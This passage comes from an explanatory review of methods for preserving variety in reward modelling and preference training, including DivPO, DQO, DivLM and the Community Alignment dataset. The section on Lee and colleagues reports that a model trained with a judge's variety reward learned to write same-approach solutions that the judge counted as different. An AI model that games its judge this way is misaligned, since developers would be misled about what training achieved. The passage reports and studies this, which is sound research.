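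PersonaJudge also failed to reliably beat a rule that always gives each person's most frequent label. It did 1.9 points worse than the rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, though that lead could be due to chance. The rule is a weak baseline because it ignores the answers, so it would be useless for labelling.

The simulation was less accurate for people who disagreed with others more often (correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness). A pool of simulated annotators would therefore be most accurate for the people whose votes resemble the majority's, who add the least variety. The highest achievable accuracy is unknown, because nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pairs again. If they were as inconsistent as Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, whose choices matched their own ratings 60% of the time, an accuracy of 58% would be close to the limit.

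The explanations were the most useful kind of example, but they took about five times as long to collect as logs of clicks and reading times. The logs often made the predictions worse. Using invented people takes much less work. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model score answers as 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Ten model judges scored the same answers on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity, and the researchers trained a small model to predict the persona's score from those ten scores.

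When they drew one persona at random for each answer, the small model explained 58% of the variation in scores, compared with almost 70% when they averaged all 14 personas. Averaging makes the scores easier to predict because it cancels out the personas' disagreements, so a developer who chose the set-up with the better fit would get less variety.

The personas probably didn't disagree very much. The small model explained 58% of the variation in scores without any input identifying the persona, so differences between personas can account for at most about 42%. A good fit also doesn't show that the personas represent real people. A prompt to score like a child may produce scores based on a language model's associations with children, which could be stereotypes that few real children fit. PersonaJudge at least starts from a real person's decisions.

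### Labels that record disagreement

A developer can also keep a single judge and record how contested each pair is. Padmakumar and colleagues did this by sampling ten verdicts per pair from Llama 3 70B. If $k$ of the ten favour one answer, the pair gets a margin of

$$m = \frac{|k-5|}{5}.$$

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6, and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The reward model then trains on the original human labels with the loss

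$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the winner and loser. A larger margin pushes the two scores further apart.

This helped on prompts with several right answers and made almost no difference on the others, but the results varied between datasets. The correlation with people's estimates rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM and fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on WebGPT, a set of answers to factual questions. These figures are rough because they come from only 25 pairs per dataset.

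The formula has two weaknesses as a way to preserve variety. A 5–5 vote restores the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which does not bring the scores of a contested pair closer together. The margin also ignores which answer the ten verdicts favour. If all ten contradict the human label, the loss still applies the largest margin in favour of the human's choice, as though they had all agreed with it.

A soft label avoids both problems. If a share $s$ of the votes goes to answer A, the loss is

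$$-s\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-s)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A),$$

and a 5–5 vote makes the ideal gap zero. But ten samples from one model measure its own uncertainty, which may not match the disagreement among people. Padmakumar and colleagues would prefer several human labels for each pair but consider it too expensive to annotate existing datasets again. Their substitute needs ten model calls per pair.

Reward models can also predict a whole distribution of scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. The model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained to predict a spread of opinion was as accurate as ordinary ones, so recording disagreement needn't reduce quality. But reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so the developer must still reduce the distribution to one score. Suppose half of readers give an experimental poem 5 and half give it 1, while everyone gives a conventional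 poem 3. The averages are equal, but a developer who uses a low percentile, to avoid answers that some people hate, will always favour the conventional poem. Predicting disagreement can therefore make a model's output less varied, depending on how the developer uses the prediction.

### Choosing unusual answers that are good enough

Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, leaves the judge alone and changes which answers become the winner and loser in each training pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, describe the following steps:

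1. Sample many answers to a prompt from the model.
2. Score each one with a reward model.
3. Put the answers near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another.
4. Take the most unusual answer in the top group as the winner and the most ordinary one in the bottom group as the loser.
5. Train on these pairs with the usual DPO loss.

Suppose 100 poems have scores ranging from 0 to 10, and the developer sets the threshold at 30%. Any poem scoring 7 or more could be the winner, and any poem scoring 3 or less could be the loser. Ordinary DPO would pick the 10 as the winner, while DivPO might pick an odd poem that scored 7.5. With a threshold of zero, the two methods choose the same pair.

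In Lanchantin and colleagues' first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B invented people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before the experiment's training, the model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Among 10,000 samples, the number of different names, cities and jobs averaged 24.1% of the number of valid answers. This fell to 8.5% after DPO that generated new answers during training, and rose to 54.1% after DivPO trained the same way. The "45.6%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the percentage-point difference between the last two figures. Quality barely changed, but the reward in this task only checked the format of the answer, so the method didn't have to counteract a judge's preferences.

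In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the lists. With a threshold of 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more variety in wording than DPO, but its reward score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, including "witness" 11 times. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score.

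The gain was much smaller for whole stories. The researchers gave each model's word lists to the starting model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each:

| Source of the word lists | Different words in 16 stories | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% threshold | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 20% threshold | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, 30% threshold | 814 | 0.1600 |
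| DivPO, 50% threshold | 921 | 0.1528 |

At 30%, the stories had 15% more distinct words than with DPO, and their score was about 2% lower. To get more variety than the starting model produces, the developer has to accept a slightly lower score than that model's. ArmoRM both selected the training pairs for the word lists and scored the results, so people might judge the loss in quality to be larger or smaller.

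DivPO also depends on the judge's scores, because they determine which answers pass its threshold. If the reward model gives every unrhymed poem 4 out of 10, none can be chosen as the preferred answer at a threshold of 30%, however unusual it is. The method widens the choice among answers the judge already scores highly, so it works best when the judge's scores are close together. Raising the threshold lets in more low-scoring answers, including bad ones.

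### Rewarding variety during training

How a developer defines "unusual" also affects how varied the output is. In the word-list task, defining it by the starting model's own probabilities worked best, producing 35.1% more distinct words than the starting model. Asking a large language model to pick the most and least varied lists produced only 2% more.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, object that probabilities and word counts capture only surface differences. Their method, DQO, uses embeddings to reward variety in meaning. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $k$ answers and training maximises

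$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha\log\det(L) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $L$ is the table of similarities between the answers' embeddings and $\alpha$ sets the weight of variety. For two answers with a similarity of $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones. If two answers in a group of three are identical, the determinant is zero even when the third is completely different. (In practice, the researchers add an identity matrix to $L$ so that the logarithm can't become infinite.)

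A model can score well on average distance with less variety than the determinant requires. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend cities and rewarded average distance, two cities dominated its 100 recommendations. When they rewarded the determinant instead, the model recommended a much wider range of cities. They also report more variety in meaning, without a loss of quality, in summaries, stories, instruction following and school mathematics.

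A later test in mathematics was less favourable to DQO. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, counted how many different approaches a model used in 16 correct solutions to a problem, treating solutions that differ only in wording or notation as one approach. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on correctness alone gave 1.76 approaches and 37.1% accuracy on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 1.51 approaches and 31.9% accuracy for DQO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, DQO gave slightly more approaches than correctness alone (1.85 compared with 1.79), but accuracy was about a point lower.

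An obvious response is to have a model judge recognise the approaches and reward variety directly. Lee and colleagues tried this on the smaller model. A Qwen judge sorted the correct solutions into groups by approach, and a solution earned more if few others shared its group. GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, then counted the approaches independently:

| Training | Approaches counted by GPT-5.2 | Approaches counted by the Qwen judge |
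|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| With a reward for variety (three versions) | 1.43–1.50 | 1.66–1.79 |

All three versions left the model with less variety than training on correctness alone, according to GPT-5.2. In the version the researchers followed most closely, variety fell 18% according to the Qwen judge used in training and 38% according to GPT-5.2. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that used the same approach but that the Qwen judge would count as different. Accuracy didn't fall, so a developer who tracked only accuracy and the Qwen judge's count would have missed most of the loss.

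GPT-5.2 could have quirks, but it matched the human reference labels on 85% of test pairs, and the researchers say their conclusions held with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The judge's reward may not be the only cause of the problem. The researchers added it to an existing training method, and that method left the model with 1.52 approaches when it rewarded different wording and 1.88 when it rewarded different equations. They also tested the judge's reward on only one small model and in one field.

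Stories need a different definition of variety, and *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* offers one in its method, DivLM. DivLM first trains a model further on 18 million tokens of novels and stories, then uses reinforcement learning on groups of stories written for the same prompt. A model judge assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three styles and one of three tones. A story gets a higher reward when the group is spread evenly over these categories and when the story's characters and places have names that other stories don't use. It gets this reward only if it passes a check that includes whether it follows the prompt and reaches an ending.

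The quality check leaves less room for a judge's taste than DivPO's threshold does, because it doesn't assess whether the story is enjoyable. Variety scores were more than 9% higher on average than with other methods, and the paper reports no loss of overall quality. Embedding distance also increased, although training didn't reward it. This is some reassurance against the problem in mathematics, but a policy could still learn to write stories that only look like different genres to the judge. The researchers also chose the even spread of genres, and readers may not want as many horror stories as romances. The extra training and the repeated judging of every story require more computation.

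### Collecting more varied human labels

Varied judges can only choose among the answers they are given. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues made this the central problem in their 2025 work on the Community Alignment dataset. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. When the candidate answers are all similar, annotators with different values may have to choose between answers that none of them wants, and their labels can't show how they differ.

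The remedy was to prompt a model for a set of deliberately different answers instead of sampling each one independently. Training methods learned people's differing preferences better from such sets. The researchers then used this approach to collect almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in the five countries. A developer could generate varied candidates for model judges in the same way, at little cost. Recruiting people from several countries is the expensive part, and no panel or persona prompt has yet been shown to replace it.

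A developer with a fixed budget must also choose between labelling many pairs once and labelling fewer pairs several times. Suppose the budget covers 30,000 votes and 60% of people prefer rhymed poems. With one vote on each of 30,000 pairs, rhyme wins about 60% of the time. With a majority of three on each of 10,000 pairs, it wins about 65% of the time. If 75% of people preferred rhyme, the majority vote would raise its share of wins from 75% to 84%. Majority voting therefore costs three times as much per pair and makes the labels more like those of a judge that always picks the rhymed poem.

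Li and colleagues cite Dorner and Hardt's finding that, under certain assumptions about comparisons between two options, labelling more items can be better than repeating labels when the budget is large enough. Repeated votes are more useful if the developer keeps each one along with the annotator's identity. A practical compromise is to collect single votes on most pairs and have the same group of people label a smaller shared set. The shared set would let the developer separate stable tastes from noise and check whether a panel or a simulated annotator reproduces those tastes.
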